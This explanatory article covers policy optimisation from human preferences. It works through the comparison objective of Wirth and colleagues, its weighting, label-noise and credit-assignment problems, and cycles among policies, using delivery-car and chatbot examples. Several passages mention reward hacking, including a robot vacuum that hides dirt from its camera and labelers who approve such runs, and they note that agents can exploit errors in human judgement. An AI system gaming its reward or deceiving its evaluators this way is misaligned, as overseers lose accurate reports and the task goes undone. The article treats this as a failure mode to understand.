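# Policy optimisation from human preferences: maximising compliance with labelers' comparisons

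## Policies, trajectories and comparisons

Policy optimisation from human preferences is a family of machine-learning methods in which an agent learns how to behave from a person's choices between pairs of its behaviours, rather than from a written formula for good behaviour. The person, or labeler, might, for example, watch two clips of a robot or read two answers from a chatbot and pick the better one. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) states the aim as a policy that "maximally complies with the given set of preferences". Researchers have used these methods to train simulated robots, players of Atari games and large language models. Sometimes a second model makes the comparisons instead of a person.

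### A car on a grid, and a chatbot

In this example, a delivery car moves on a grid of road cells. The example simplifies a task that Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave to human labelers in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). The cell the car occupies is its *state*, s. In each state the car takes an *action*, a, which moves it one cell up, down, left or right. A *policy*, π, gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. Suppose the destination is three cells to the right of the start, and in every state an untrained policy moves the car right with probability 0.7 and in each other direction with probability 0.1.

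A *trajectory*, τ, is a sequence of states and actions, and a *segment* is an unbroken piece of one. On the direct route the car drives right three times. On the detour it goes one cell left and then right four times. The probability that a policy produces a given trajectory is a product:

Pr(τ | π) = μ(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × δ(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × δ(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

Here μ is the probability of starting in a state, and δ is the probability that an action in one state leads to a particular next state. The car always starts in the same cell and its moves always succeed, so both equal 1 along both routes. The direct route then has probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and the detour 0.1 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.024. Training can change only the π factors, because the environment fixes μ and δ.

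The same scheme fits a language model. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the trajectory is the finished response. If the prompt asks why the sky is blue, one response might explain how air scatters sunlight, while another claims that the sky reflects the sea. The labeler picks the first. One can also treat a whole response as a single action, so that the segment has length one. Knox and colleagues point out that the most notable applications to language models did this.

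### A decision process without rewards

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by trial and error, normally works with a Markov decision process: states, actions, the probabilities μ and δ, and a reward function that scores each action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Wirth and colleagues take the reward function out and put a probability in its place, ρ(τ₁ ≻ τ₂), the chance that the labeler prefers τ₁ to τ₂. The learner never observes ρ. It has only a set of N recorded choices,

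ζ = { τᵢ₁ ≻ τᵢ₂ : i = 1, …, N },

where the trajectory on the left of each pair is the preferred one and the trajectory on the right is the rejected one. Because labelers make mistakes, ρ is a probability and not a fixed verdict, and two recorded choices can flatly contradict each other.

A common simplification is to assume that one trajectory always wins, so that ρ(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = 1 − ρ(τ₂ ≻ τ₁). Actual labeling interfaces tend to allow other answers. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues let labelers declare a tie or say that they could not compare the two clips. The researchers recorded a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded the pairs that labelers could not compare.

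Many methods assume that the labeler's choices reflect a hidden reward function, so the vocabulary of rewards is still needed. A *reward* is a number for one step. In the delivery task of Knox and colleagues, a move on plain road earns −1, arriving earns +50 and running into a sheep earns −50. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, sometimes with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ. Without discounting, the direct route has a return of −1 − 1 + 50 = 48 and the detour has a return of 46. The *value* of a state is the expected return from there on under some policy. At the start, under the best policy, it is 48. The *advantage* of an action is the change in expected return from taking that action first and following the policy afterwards. For the best policy, going left at the start has an advantage of 46 − 48 = −2, and going right has an advantage of 0.

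The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), recurs in the mathematics and turns any number into a probability. For example, 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes about 0.88 and −2 becomes about 0.12. Under the contested assumption that people's choices follow the logistic function of the difference in return, a labeler would pick the direct route over the detour, whose return is 2 lower, about 88 per cent of the time.

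The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution p has moved from another distribution q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) ).

Suppose a language model has two possible responses to a prompt, with probabilities of 0.5 each before training and 0.9 and 0.1 afterwards. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the trained policy from the old one is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.37. The divergence is zero only when the distributions are identical, and it is not symmetric, since the divergence of the old policy from the trained one is 0.51. Developers often use it as a penalty to keep a policy close to its reference policy, the one from which training started.

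### Why collect comparisons at all

Comparisons are useful when a designer cannot write the right reward function. Wirth and colleagues list four reasons why this is often the case. One is reward hacking, where the agent collects the reward without doing the task. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner is rewarded when its camera no longer registers any dirt, so it can get the reward by covering the dirt up.

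Reward shaping causes a related difficulty. A reward that comes only on arrival gives a learner little guidance, so designers add smaller rewards along the way, and these can outweigh the reward for reaching the goal. In the delivery task, coins are worth +1 and stay in place after the car passes, so a coin can at best cancel the penalty for driving on the road. If coins were worth +2, a car could move back and forth between two neighbouring coins and gain a point per move indefinitely without making a delivery.

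Some outcomes ought to carry an infinite penalty. Wirth and colleagues cite work on cancer treatment, where no benefit should outweigh the death of a patient. Standard algorithms can't handle infinite numbers, so the designer picks an arbitrary finite penalty, which enough smaller penalties can outweigh. With −50 for a sheep and −1 per road cell, a car with more than a hundred cells still to cross would score better by hitting a sheep beside it than by driving to its destination. The 10 × 10 grid is too small for this to matter, but it would matter on a larger map with the same numbers. Finally, the designer may have to balance several goals, such as speed and fuel use. Nobody knows the proper weights in advance, so the designer has to try one set after another.

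A comparison replaces such numbers with a judgement on a concrete case. The labeler only has to say which of two drives was better, not how many minutes of delay a sheep is worth. The trade-off is still implicit in the labeler's choices, and so are the labeler's blind spots. Someone who sees only the vacuum cleaner's camera feed, for example, may well approve of a run that leaves dirt hidden. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists the exploitation of errors in human judgement among the possible pitfalls of the approach.

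Learning from demonstrations also avoids the need to design a reward function, but it requires somebody who can perform the task. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) observe in *APRIL* that an expert in swarm robotics can hardly design a reward or demonstrate the target behaviour, but can often still rank what the robots do. Much the same is true for a simulated robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's. Imitation learners also struggle to outperform their demonstrators.

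Christiano and colleagues found that in some domains people could give comparisons more easily than absolute scores, and that comparisons were just as useful for learning. A labeler who gives scores has to apply the same standard across hundreds of clips, whereas one who makes a comparison only has to judge two clips against each other. A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, so a learner needs many comparisons, but they are quick to make. The contractors took three to five seconds per pair on average, and each experiment with human feedback used between 30 minutes and five hours of labeling.

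### Comparing actions, states or trajectories

Labelers can compare things of different sizes, and the size decides how the work divides between labeler and algorithm.

In an *action comparison*, the labeler sees one state and chooses between two possible actions, such as turning a car left or right at a junction. The algorithm's task is fairly simple, since it only has to select the most preferred action in each state and generalise to states that nobody labeled. The comparison is hard for the labeler, who has to know the long-term outcome of each action to answer well. Answers based only on immediate effects are difficult to use, because Wirth and colleagues see no clear way to trade off short-term choices made in different states. Comparing actions is even harder with robots, as *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) notes that people find it hard to tell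 whether a single action is good when the body performing it is not human.

In a *state comparison*, the labeler judges which of two situations is better, for instance a car two cells from the destination or a car five cells away but on a coin. This is slightly less demanding because the labeler need not compare individual actions, though they must still estimate how things will go from there. The algorithm also needs to know which actions lead to which states before it can turn the answers into a policy. If labelers judge only the momentary appeal of a state, their answers don't determine whether one visit to an excellent state is worth more than many visits to a fairly good one.

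In a *trajectory comparison*, the labeler sees what happened, for example that one car drove straight to the destination and the other wandered. If the clips run to the end, the labeler does not need to predict anything. Wirth and colleagues consider this the least demanding form for the labeler. It is also the most widely used and the most general, since an action comparison is formally a comparison of two one-step trajectories from the same state.

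The algorithm receives a single verdict on a whole sequence of moves and has to work out which of them earned it. This is known as the *credit-assignment problem*. Suppose that each move contributes a score that depends only on its direction, R for right and L for left. The direct route then scores 3R and the detour L + 4R, so the labeler's choice of the direct route implies only that L + R is less than zero. That fits the sensible reading, in which a left move is bad (L = −2, R = 1), but it fits equally well a reading in which driving right, towards the destination, is bad (L = 1, R = −2). Only further comparisons can distinguish the two, for example one between a single move right and a single move left from the same cell.

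Some algorithms sidestep the problem by scoring whole trajectories, using summary features such as the share of time a robot spends in each kind of situation. Others assume that the labeler's verdict reflects a sum of scores for individual steps, as in the example of the car, and fit those scores to many comparisons at once. This assumption fails if the labeler judges by something absent from the state description, such as a fact about the road that the car's sensors do not detect. Kaufmann and colleagues also cite evidence that reward models trained on pairwise comparisons are prone to causal confusion, in which the model assigns reward to an irrelevant feature that accompanied the preferred behaviour.

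Different starting points add a further ambiguity, because a labeler may prefer a clip for where it began rather than for what the agent did. In a 2017 survey, Wirth and colleagues wrote that they knew of no algorithm that could deal with trajectories from different initial states in practice. Christiano and colleagues, whose 2017 paper the survey cites, compared segments that generally began in different states and reported that their algorithm overcame the difficulty. Their success on Atari games and simulated robots suggests that the survey was too pessimistic, at least about short clips in large numbers. The issue hardly arises for a chatbot, since both responses answer the same prompt.

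Shorter clips make credit assignment easier but give the labeler less context. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds because they found them nearly as fast to compare as single frames and significantly more helpful per comparison. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work that used whole trajectories, with less than ten times the human labour.

### From swarm robots to language models

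The field goes back to two papers from 2011. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, had a robot demonstrate a policy and asked an expert to rank it against earlier ones. They fitted an estimate of the return to the rankings and used it to propose the next policy. They tested this method on a robot in a maze and on two robots that had to synchronise. Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, independently trained an agent to rank the actions available in each state. In 2012 Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, inferred a policy from comparisons between pairs of short trajectories with the same starting state, though their labeler was a program that knew the target policy. Christiano and colleagues introduced deep neural networks and non-expert human labelers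 in 2017. They trained agents on Atari games and simulated robotics tasks with feedback on less than one per cent of the agents' interactions, and about an hour of labeling was enough to teach new behaviours such as a backflip. Researchers began applying the approach to language models in 2019, and the name reinforcement learning from human feedback came into use from about 2021.

Researchers have used comparisons to learn a policy, a *preference model* or a *utility function*. To learn a policy directly, the algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters until its behaviour fits the recorded choices. A preference model predicts which of two actions the labeler would choose in a given state. The car has four moves, so the model compares six pairs, and the car takes the move that wins most often. A utility function assigns every trajectory a number, which replaces the missing reward. An ordinary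 reinforcement-learning algorithm can then maximise this function and score new trajectories without going back to the labeler, although any errors in the estimate carry over to the policy. Christiano and colleagues learned a utility function, and so did most of their successors. Kaufmann and colleagues report that for a long time almost nobody trained a policy without a learned reward, until the fine-tuning of language models revived the approach. Without a utility function to maximise, the algorithm needs some other measure of how well a policy fits the comparisons.

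## How comparisons become an objective for the policy

Wirth and colleagues build this measure from the probabilities of whole trajectories. In their definition, a policy satisfies the comparison τ₁ ≻ τ₂ if it makes the preferred trajectory more probable than the rejected one:

Pr(τ₁ | π) > Pr(τ₂ | π).

Suppose a labeler picked the direct route over the detour. The untrained delivery car already satisfies this comparison, because it is more likely to take the direct route (probability 0.343) than the detour (0.024). But it does something else in the other 63 per cent of runs, so it can satisfy the comparison without driving well. The size of the gap doesn't matter either, so a policy with probabilities of 0.300001 and 0.3 would also satisfy the comparison. When two recorded choices contradict each other, no policy can satisfy both.

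Wirth and colleagues therefore replace the condition with a quantity to maximise. For a single comparison, the best policy π* is the one with the largest difference between the two probabilities:

π* = arg max ( Pr(τ₁ | π) − Pr(τ₂ | π) ).

Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024) give the same objective seven years later in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. The untrained car scores 0.343 − 0.024 = 0.319. A car that always drives right scores 1, the highest possible value, because it produces the preferred trajectory every time. Some environments make that score unattainable. If each move to the right succeeded only 80 per cent of the time, a car that always tried to drive right would complete the direct route with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and no policy could do better.

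### Adding up many comparisons

Machine-learning algorithms usually minimise a *loss*, a number that is lower when the result is better. The loss on one comparison is the difference with its sign reversed:

L(π, τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = −( Pr(τ₁ | π) − Pr(τ₂ | π) ).

With N comparisons there are N losses, and a change to the policy that lowers one may raise another. Wirth and colleagues point out that, without further information, this is a multi-objective problem with no single best answer. It has a set of *Pareto-optimal* policies, those for which no other policy lowers one loss without raising another. To select one policy, they add the losses together and give each comparison a weight αᵢ that expresses its importance:

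L(π, ζ) = α₁ L(π, ζ₁) + α₂ L(π, ζ₂) + … + α_N L(π, ζ_N).

The probability of a trajectory appears in this sum once for every comparison that included it. Grouping these terms gives the trajectory a net score, the total weight of the comparisons it won minus the total weight of those it lost. Minimising the loss means maximising the average net score of the trajectories that the policy produces. An unconstrained policy minimises the loss by always producing the trajectory with the highest net score.

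Suppose there are three trajectories, A, B and C, and the policy can produce them with any probabilities pA, pB and pC that add up to 1. Every comparison has a weight of 1. The labeler compares A with B ten times, and picks A seven times and B three times. The sum of the differences is

7(pA − pB) + 3(pB − pA) = 4(pA − pB),

which is highest when pA = 1. The trained policy always produces A, and the three choices of B leave no trace in its behaviour. A policy that imitated the labeler, with A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, would score 1.6 instead of 4.

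The optimum would be the same if the labeler had chosen A six times or all ten. This is sensible if the choices of B were mistakes, but it loses information if they came from a second labeler with different tastes or from someone who likes some variety. With few labels, chance can also change the optimum. Someone who picks A 70 per cent of the time will pick B more often than A in about 5 per cent of sets of ten choices, and will split evenly in another 10 per cent. After an even split, the sum is zero for every policy, including one that always produces C, which the labeler has never judged.

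### When the best trajectory loses

Now suppose the labeler picks A over B once and B over C five times. These choices don't conflict, and they put A first, B second and C last. With equal weights, however, the sum is

(pA − pB) + 5(pB − pC) = pA + 4pB − 5pC.

The objective is highest when pB = 1, so the optimal policy always produces B, although the only label that compares A with B favours A. B has a net score of 4 because it won five comparisons against a weak response and lost one to A, while A won its only comparison and has a score of 1. A chess league that ranked players by wins minus losses would have the same problem if some players faced mostly beginners.

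Every mixture of A and B is Pareto-optimal here, since moving probability from A to B improves the fit to one set of labels and worsens the fit to the other. The weights determine whether A or B scores higher. If the label for A over B had a weight of w, A would score w and B would score 5 − w, so A would score higher whenever w was above 2.5. Wirth and colleagues therefore advise that comparisons involving the least dominated trajectories, those that lose to few others or none, should usually have the highest weight. A policy has to choose among the best options, and comparisons between lower-ranked ones provide little information about that choice.

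The survey borrows the weighted sum from research on ranking items such as search results. *The asymptotics of ranking algorithms* (Duchi, Mackey and Jordan, 2013) gives each item a score and adds up the weights of the pairs that the scores put in the wrong order. This loss is zero for any scores that put A above B and B above C, so the three items cause no difficulty. The difficulty appears when probabilities replace the scores and differences between them replace the count of wrongly ordered pairs. Probabilities must add up to 1, so the policy can raise pB only by lowering pA or pC.

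Minimising the number of wrongly ordered pairs is computationally intractable in general, so researchers use smoother substitutes. Duchi and colleagues proved that many common substitutes for pairwise data can fail to lead to the best ranking, even with unlimited data and little noise. They recommend combining the judgements before fitting the scores. One simple way to do this in the example is to average the labels for each pair. The five labels for B over C then count as one, the sum becomes (pA − pB) + (pB − pC) = pA − pC, and A wins. But a pair with one label now counts as much as a pair with five, so a single mistaken label matters more.

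*Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for language models that avoids accumulating repeated pairs. The method arranges the responses to a prompt in a graph, with an arrow from each response to every response ranked below it. Each response that beats at least one other contributes one term to the loss, in which it competes with everything it beats. If A ranks above B and B above C, A competes with B and C together, and B competes with C. The method outperformed training on separate pairs in tests of mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and the resulting rankings contain no cycles. A human labeler may well prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the graph cannot represent such a cycle.

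### Choosing the weights

Wirth and colleagues found that every algorithm in their survey gave all comparisons the same weight. Many of them got an effect similar to unequal weighting by choosing carefully which comparisons to ask for. If an algorithm mostly compares new trajectories with the best one so far, most of its labels involve the best trajectories. In the example, two more labels for A over B would raise A's score to 3 and lower B's to 2. Christiano and colleagues instead trained several reward models and asked about the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. This concentrates labels where the models are uncertain, which is not necessarily among the best trajectories. In some tasks, choosing pairs this way made performance worse.

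The survey makes an exception for dangerous behaviour. To prevent serious accidents, it may be more important to get the comparisons with high-risk trajectories right, and Wirth and colleagues suggest that much larger weights on them could make a policy averse to risk. Suppose a sheep is standing on the road, and the delivery car can either wait or drive on. If it drives on, it hits the sheep with probability h and otherwise passes safely. The labeler prefers passing to waiting and waiting to hitting the sheep, and gives one label for each. If the car drives on with probability q, and the comparison between waiting and hitting has a weight of α, the sum is

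[ (1 − h)q − (1 − q) ] + α[ (1 − q) − hq ].

With equal weights, this is highest when the car drives on unless a collision is more likely than not. With α = 1.5 the car waits if the risk is above 20 per cent, and with α = 2 it waits at any risk. Raising α makes the car more cautious, but somebody has to choose its value, and the labeler's two answers don't determine how much risk is acceptable. Choosing α is much the same problem as deciding how many points to deduct for hitting a sheep, which is the problem comparisons were supposed to avoid.

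Later work has tried to derive weights from other information. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) describes two pairs of solutions with known rewards. In the first pair, the rewards differ by 10, and the policy gives the two solutions almost the same probability. In the second, the rewards differ by only 0.01, but the policy makes the worse solution far more probable. The logistic loss is 0.69 for the first pair and 2.58 for the second, so training concentrates on the second, even though its solutions are almost equally good. Weighting each pair by its reward gap corrects this. In combinatorial optimisation a program can calculate the gap, but a person's choice between two clips does not show how large it is.

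Another approach is to give more weight to behaviour that the current policy is likely to produce. Zhou and colleagues did this for language models in 2024 with Weighted Preference Optimization. As *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) explains, the weighting imitates some of the benefits of collecting new comparisons while using a fixed set of old ones. The algorithm treats the weights as constants when it updates the policy, since otherwise it could lower the loss just by shrinking them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this weighting a reasonable heuristic but argues that a proper correction would divide the response's current probability by its probability under the policy that generated the data. For example, if one response's probability has gone from 0.4 to 0.2 and another's from 0.001 to 0.02, the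 heuristic gives the first ten times the weight of the second, while the correction gives the second forty times the weight of the first.

### Long trajectories and unknown environments

Apart from the weights, the objective has a numerical problem. If a policy takes the recorded action with probability 0.9 at each of 100 steps, it reproduces the whole trajectory with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003, or about once in 38,000 runs. For 1,000 steps the probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶, too small for a standard 32-bit floating-point number to represent. The same problem arises with long responses from a language model. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) proves that the probability of a response of a given length falls exponentially with that length if the model's chance of stopping at each token never drops below some fixed value. With a 1 per cent chance of stopping at each token, fewer than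 one response in a hundred would run past 500 tokens.

Such small probabilities also distort training. Most algorithms adjust a policy's parameters θ along the *gradient*, the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. For the probability of a trajectory, it obeys the identity

∇ Pr(τ | π) = Pr(τ | π) × ∇ log Pr(τ | π).

The gradient for a trajectory shrinks along with its probability. If the preferred trajectory has a probability of 0.00003 and the rejected one 0.1, and their log-probabilities are about equally sensitive to the parameters, the push against the rejected trajectory is more than 3,000 times as strong as the push towards the preferred one, so the policy mostly learns what to avoid.

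The usual remedy is to work with logarithms, which turn the product of probabilities into a sum:

log Pr(τ | π) = log μ(s₀) + Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ) + Σ log δ(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

Only the middle term depends on the policy's parameters. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the terms for the environment vanish from the gradient, so an algorithm does not need to know them. It can calculate the gradient for the delivery car from the recorded states and actions, without knowing how often the wheels slip. With raw probabilities, the factor Pr(τ | π) remains in front of the gradient and contains every δ along the route. Wirth and colleagues therefore describe their objective as difficult to compute directly, and the algorithms they survey use substitutes. For example, Wilson and colleagues judged a policy by whether its trajectories were closer to the preferred clip than to the rejected one.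 This gives credit for near misses, but a meaningful distance between trajectories is hard to define in many tasks.

Later objectives mostly keep the difference between two scores but define the scores differently. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) writes the common form as a loss on the preferred response's score minus the rejected response's score. In the survey's version, each score is a raw probability. Many methods for language models instead use a log-probability, often measured relative to the reference policy.

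Taking logarithms changes the meaning of the objective as well as its scale. A difference between probabilities can't exceed 1, and reaches 1 only if the policy produces the preferred trajectory every time, while a difference between log-probabilities has no upper limit. If the policy gives the preferred trajectory A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1, their natural logarithms differ by about 2.2. With probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001, the difference rises to about 4.6, although the policy now produces something else almost 99 per cent of the time. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that both responses can lose probability even while their ratio moves in the preferred direction.

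Length also matters, because each additional token multiplies the answer's probability by a number no greater than 1. Suppose the labeler prefers a thorough answer of 100 tokens to a curt one of three, and the model gives each token of the curt answer a probability of 0.5. The curt answer then has a probability of 0.125, and the thorough answer would need an average of about 0.98 per token to be more probable. One remedy is to divide each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this makes it harder for a model to gain from length alone but can make the model worse at following instructions, and the version without division is more common in production.

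### Behaviour that nobody compared

A trajectory that appears in no comparison has a net score of zero, however good or bad it is, so the objective ranks it above any trajectory that lost more often than it won. Suppose the labeler in the sheep example has seen the car wait and has seen it pass safely, and preferred passing, but has never seen a collision. The sum is then (1 − h)q − (1 − q), which is highest when the car always drives on, even if it hits the sheep 99 times out of 100. This is because a collision scores zero, while waiting scores −1.

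A neural network policy uses the same parameters in many situations, so training it on one pair of trajectories also changes its behaviour elsewhere. That change may be useful, but the comparisons do not control it. A utility function can score unlabeled trajectories, but Wirth and colleagues caution that it is unclear how its loss relates to the policy's loss, because the environment constrains the policy but does not affect the utility. Researchers nevertheless assume that maximising expected utility will produce more of the preferred trajectories.

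### What the objective assumes about the labeler

The objective assumes that the labeler can compare any two trajectories. In *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues describe a case where this is unreasonable. They simulated six months of chemotherapy for 1,000 patients and ranked any course of treatment the patient survived above any the patient did not. If the patient survived both courses, they ranked one above the other only if it was at least as good on both toxicity and final tumour size. If one course left a smaller tumour and the other was less toxic, they treated the two as incomparable. Their algorithm, which learned to rank doses for each patient state, still found a policy with a lower death rate than constant or random doses.

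Wirth and Fürnkranz, in a survey also called *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish being unable to compare two options from finding them equally good. The difference objective cannot represent this distinction. If the algorithm drops the pair, the pair adds nothing to the sum, and if it records a tie as half a vote for each side, the two halves cancel. The policy's choice between the two options then depends on their comparisons with other options, including how many happened to be made. Suppose a doctor declines to choose between a harsh treatment and a mild one but prefers both to a useless one. If the doctor compares the harsh treatment with the useless one three times and the mild treatment with it twice, the optimal policy always prescribes the harsh treatment.

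The two trajectories should also begin in the same state. A trajectory's probability includes μ(s₀), the probability of its starting state, which the policy cannot change. Suppose a car starts on a main road 90 per cent of the time and on a side street 10 per cent of the time, and the labeler prefers a clip from the side street to one from the main road. A policy might reproduce the preferred clip every time it starts on the side street, and the other clip in only a fifth of its starts on the main road. The clips then have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.18, so the policy fails to satisfy the comparison even though it does exactly what the labeler liked. Wirth and Fürnkranz suggest adding an artificial first state that leads at random to the actual starting states. This makes the notation uniform, but it doesn't show whether the labeler was judging the driving or the street. The 2017 survey proposes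 correcting for the expected value of each starting state, so that the comparison reflects only what the agent added.

A third assumption is that the labeler makes a strict choice. If the interface forces one, a labeler with no preference has to pick something. If the labeler compares two equally good trajectories ten times and chooses at random each time, the result will be uneven about three times out of four, and the objective will then score one of them higher. This is harmless when those two are the only options, because either is as good as the other. But the accidental wins and losses also count towards the net scores, so they can change whether one of the two scores above a third trajectory.

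The objective treats the labeler's errors as noise that more labels will average out. This works if each answer is more likely to be right than wrong and the mistakes are independent. If a labeler picks the better of two trajectories 70 per cent of the time, the majority of 100 answers will almost certainly be correct. Real datasets often contain only one answer per pair, so there is no majority to take. Christiano and colleagues assumed that labelers answer at random 10 per cent of the time, because people still make mistakes even when one trajectory is far better than the other. Abdelkareem and colleagues describe a benchmark with simulated labelers in which two methods that learn rewards from comparisons performed well only when the labelers made no errors.

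Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, try to identify mislabelled comparisons. They give every comparison a weight between 0 and 1 that measures its reliability, not its importance. At 1 the algorithm uses the label as given, at ½ it ignores the label, and at 0 it reverses the label. The weights start at 1 and fall only where the fitted model strongly contradicts the label. When the researchers trained a language model with 10 to 30 per cent of the labels reversed, its win rate did not fall as the share of reversed labels grew.

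Any method for detecting reversed labels also has a provable limit. Suppose a labeler would pick the better response 70 per cent of the time, and each label has a 50 per cent chance of having been reversed. Even someone who knew the true preference would then be wrong 30 per cent of the time about whether a single label was reversed. Identifying every reversed label among 10,000 would require pairs for which an honest labeler picked the better response about 99.99 per cent of the time. Consistent mistakes are even harder to detect. If a labeler always approves when the robot vacuum cleaner hides the dirt, the labels agree with one another, so the model learns the same preference and the labels keep their full weight.

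## Comparing whole policies, and when a best one exists

The objectives described so far score a policy by the probability it gives to recorded trajectories. Another approach is to run two policies, show the labeler a trajectory from each, and see which policy wins more often. Wirth and colleagues write the probability that π₁ beats π₂ as an average over the trajectories that the two policies produce:

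Pr(π₁ ≻ π₂) = E[ ρ(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) ], where τ₁ comes from π₁ and τ₂ from π₂.

If this probability is above ½, π₁ is the better policy. Suppose one delivery car takes the direct route 60 per cent of the time and the detour otherwise, while another takes each route half the time. The labeler always prefers the direct route. The first car wins 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 per cent of the comparisons and loses 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 per cent. In the remaining 50 per cent both cars take the same route, and if each of these ties counts as half a win, the first car has a win rate of 55 per cent.

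This approach avoids two problems with the earlier objective. A car that hits sheep will produce collisions for the labeler to judge, so it no longer benefits from nobody having compared them. The algorithm also never has to calculate the tiny probability of one long trajectory, because it only runs the policy and records the winner of each comparison.

Weng (2017), in *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making*, calls the rule *probabilistic dominance* and relates it to elections in which one candidate beats another if more voters prefer the first. A policy that beats or ties with every other policy is a *Condorcet winner*, a term from voting theory.

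### Ranking policies by contest

*Preference-based Evolutionary Direct Policy Search* (Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues, 2013) turned this rule into a training method. It builds on evolution strategies, which keep a small population of policies, test them, select the best few and generate the next population from those. These strategies use only the order of the candidates, not the size of their scores, so comparisons can replace rewards.

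The algorithm finds the order by racing the policies. In each round, it runs every policy still in the race and compares the resulting trajectories with those of the other policies. For each pair, it calculates the share of comparisons each policy has won, with a confidence interval around that share. If the whole interval lies above ½, the algorithm counts a reliable win. It stops running a policy once these wins settle whether the policy belongs among the best few, and it ends the race when it reaches a limit on the number of runs. It then ranks the policies by the Copeland rule, also from voting theory, which orders candidates by how many opponents they beat.

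The researchers tested the method on the same kind of simulated chemotherapy that Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues used. The algorithm kept three of six candidates in each generation, and every learning method had 5,000 training episodes. After six months of treatment, the method's average death rate was 20.9 per cent, compared with 25.9 per cent for Fürnkranz and colleagues' method of ranking doses, 28.3 per cent for the same evolution strategy with numerical rewards, and 31.8 per cent for the best constant dose. Over twelve months the advantage disappeared, with a death rate of 71.1 per cent against 69.5 per cent for the method that ranked doses.

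A program made all these comparisons by applying a fixed rule to the simulated patients. With a human labeler, the time required would be a serious obstacle. Six policies form 15 pairs, and the researchers initially allowed up to 40 runs per policy, so each generation could require 40 × 40 = 1,600 comparisons per pair, or 24,000 in total. At four seconds each, about as long as Christiano and colleagues' contractors took, these would take nearly 27 hours. Sorting the 240 trajectories into a single ranking would take fewer than 2,000 comparisons, but only if the labeler could compare every pair and never contradicted an earlier answer.

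The next generation then consists of new policies with new trajectories. Wirth and colleagues point out that the algorithm can't reuse the old labels, since each new pair of policies needs its own comparisons. Closely matched policies need especially many. If one policy beats another 5 times out of 9 on average, the standard Hoeffding bound requires about 600 independent comparisons to establish with 95 per cent confidence that its win rate is above one half.

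One way to reduce the labeling work is to replace the human labeler. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) describes a system for a car-racing game in which a language model writes several reward functions and the system trains a policy on each. A vision-language model, which can process video as well as text, then compares every pair of policies, using one long trajectory from each and its footage. Ten policies need only 45 comparisons, but with one trajectory per policy, a policy's rank depends partly on how well that drive happened to go. The system ranks the policies by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the results. That model gives every policy a single score, so it produces a ranking even if the comparisons form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

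### A consistent labeler and a cycle of policies

Comparisons between policies can form a cycle even if the labeler makes no mistakes and ranks all trajectories consistently. Suppose a car can take a coast road, a hill road or a valley road, and traffic on each road determines which of three equally likely trajectories results. The labeler ranks the nine possible trajectories from 1 (worst) to 9 (best) and always picks the higher-ranked one. The coast road yields 2, 4 or 9, the hill road 1, 6 or 8, and the valley road 3, 5 or 7.

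Comparing the coast road with the hill road gives nine equally likely pairs of trajectories. The coast road's trajectory 9 beats all three from the hill road, while its trajectories 2 and 4 each beat only trajectory 1, so the coast road wins five of the nine pairs. The results of the other comparisons are below, with ties counted as half a win.

| Win rate of | against coast | against hill | against valley |
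|---|---|---|---|
| Coast (2, 4, 9) | 1/2 | 5/9 | 4/9 |
| Hill (1, 6, 8) | 4/9 | 1/2 | 5/9 |
| Valley (3, 5, 7) | 5/9 | 4/9 | 1/2 |

The coast road beats the hill road, the hill road beats the valley road, and the valley road beats the coast road, so whichever road the car takes, another would win more often than not. Pooling several people's choices can also produce cycles, but this one arises with a single labeler whose ranking is perfectly consistent.

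Under the Copeland rule, the three roads tie, since each beats one other. The result also depends on which other policies are compared. Suppose a tunnel opens that always yields a trajectory exactly as good as number 5. The tunnel beats the coast road, ties with the valley road and loses to the hill road. The hill road now has two wins and comes first, although the original three roads have not changed.

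The cycle depends on limits to what a policy can do. A policy that always yielded trajectory 9 would beat all three roads, but the car chooses only the road, not the traffic. A chatbot that answers a single prompt faces no such randomness, so if its labeler ranks the possible responses consistently, it can give the best one every time. The policy is limited again if training penalises the model for moving away from its reference policy, or if the same parameters must handle many prompts and cannot produce the best response to all of them.

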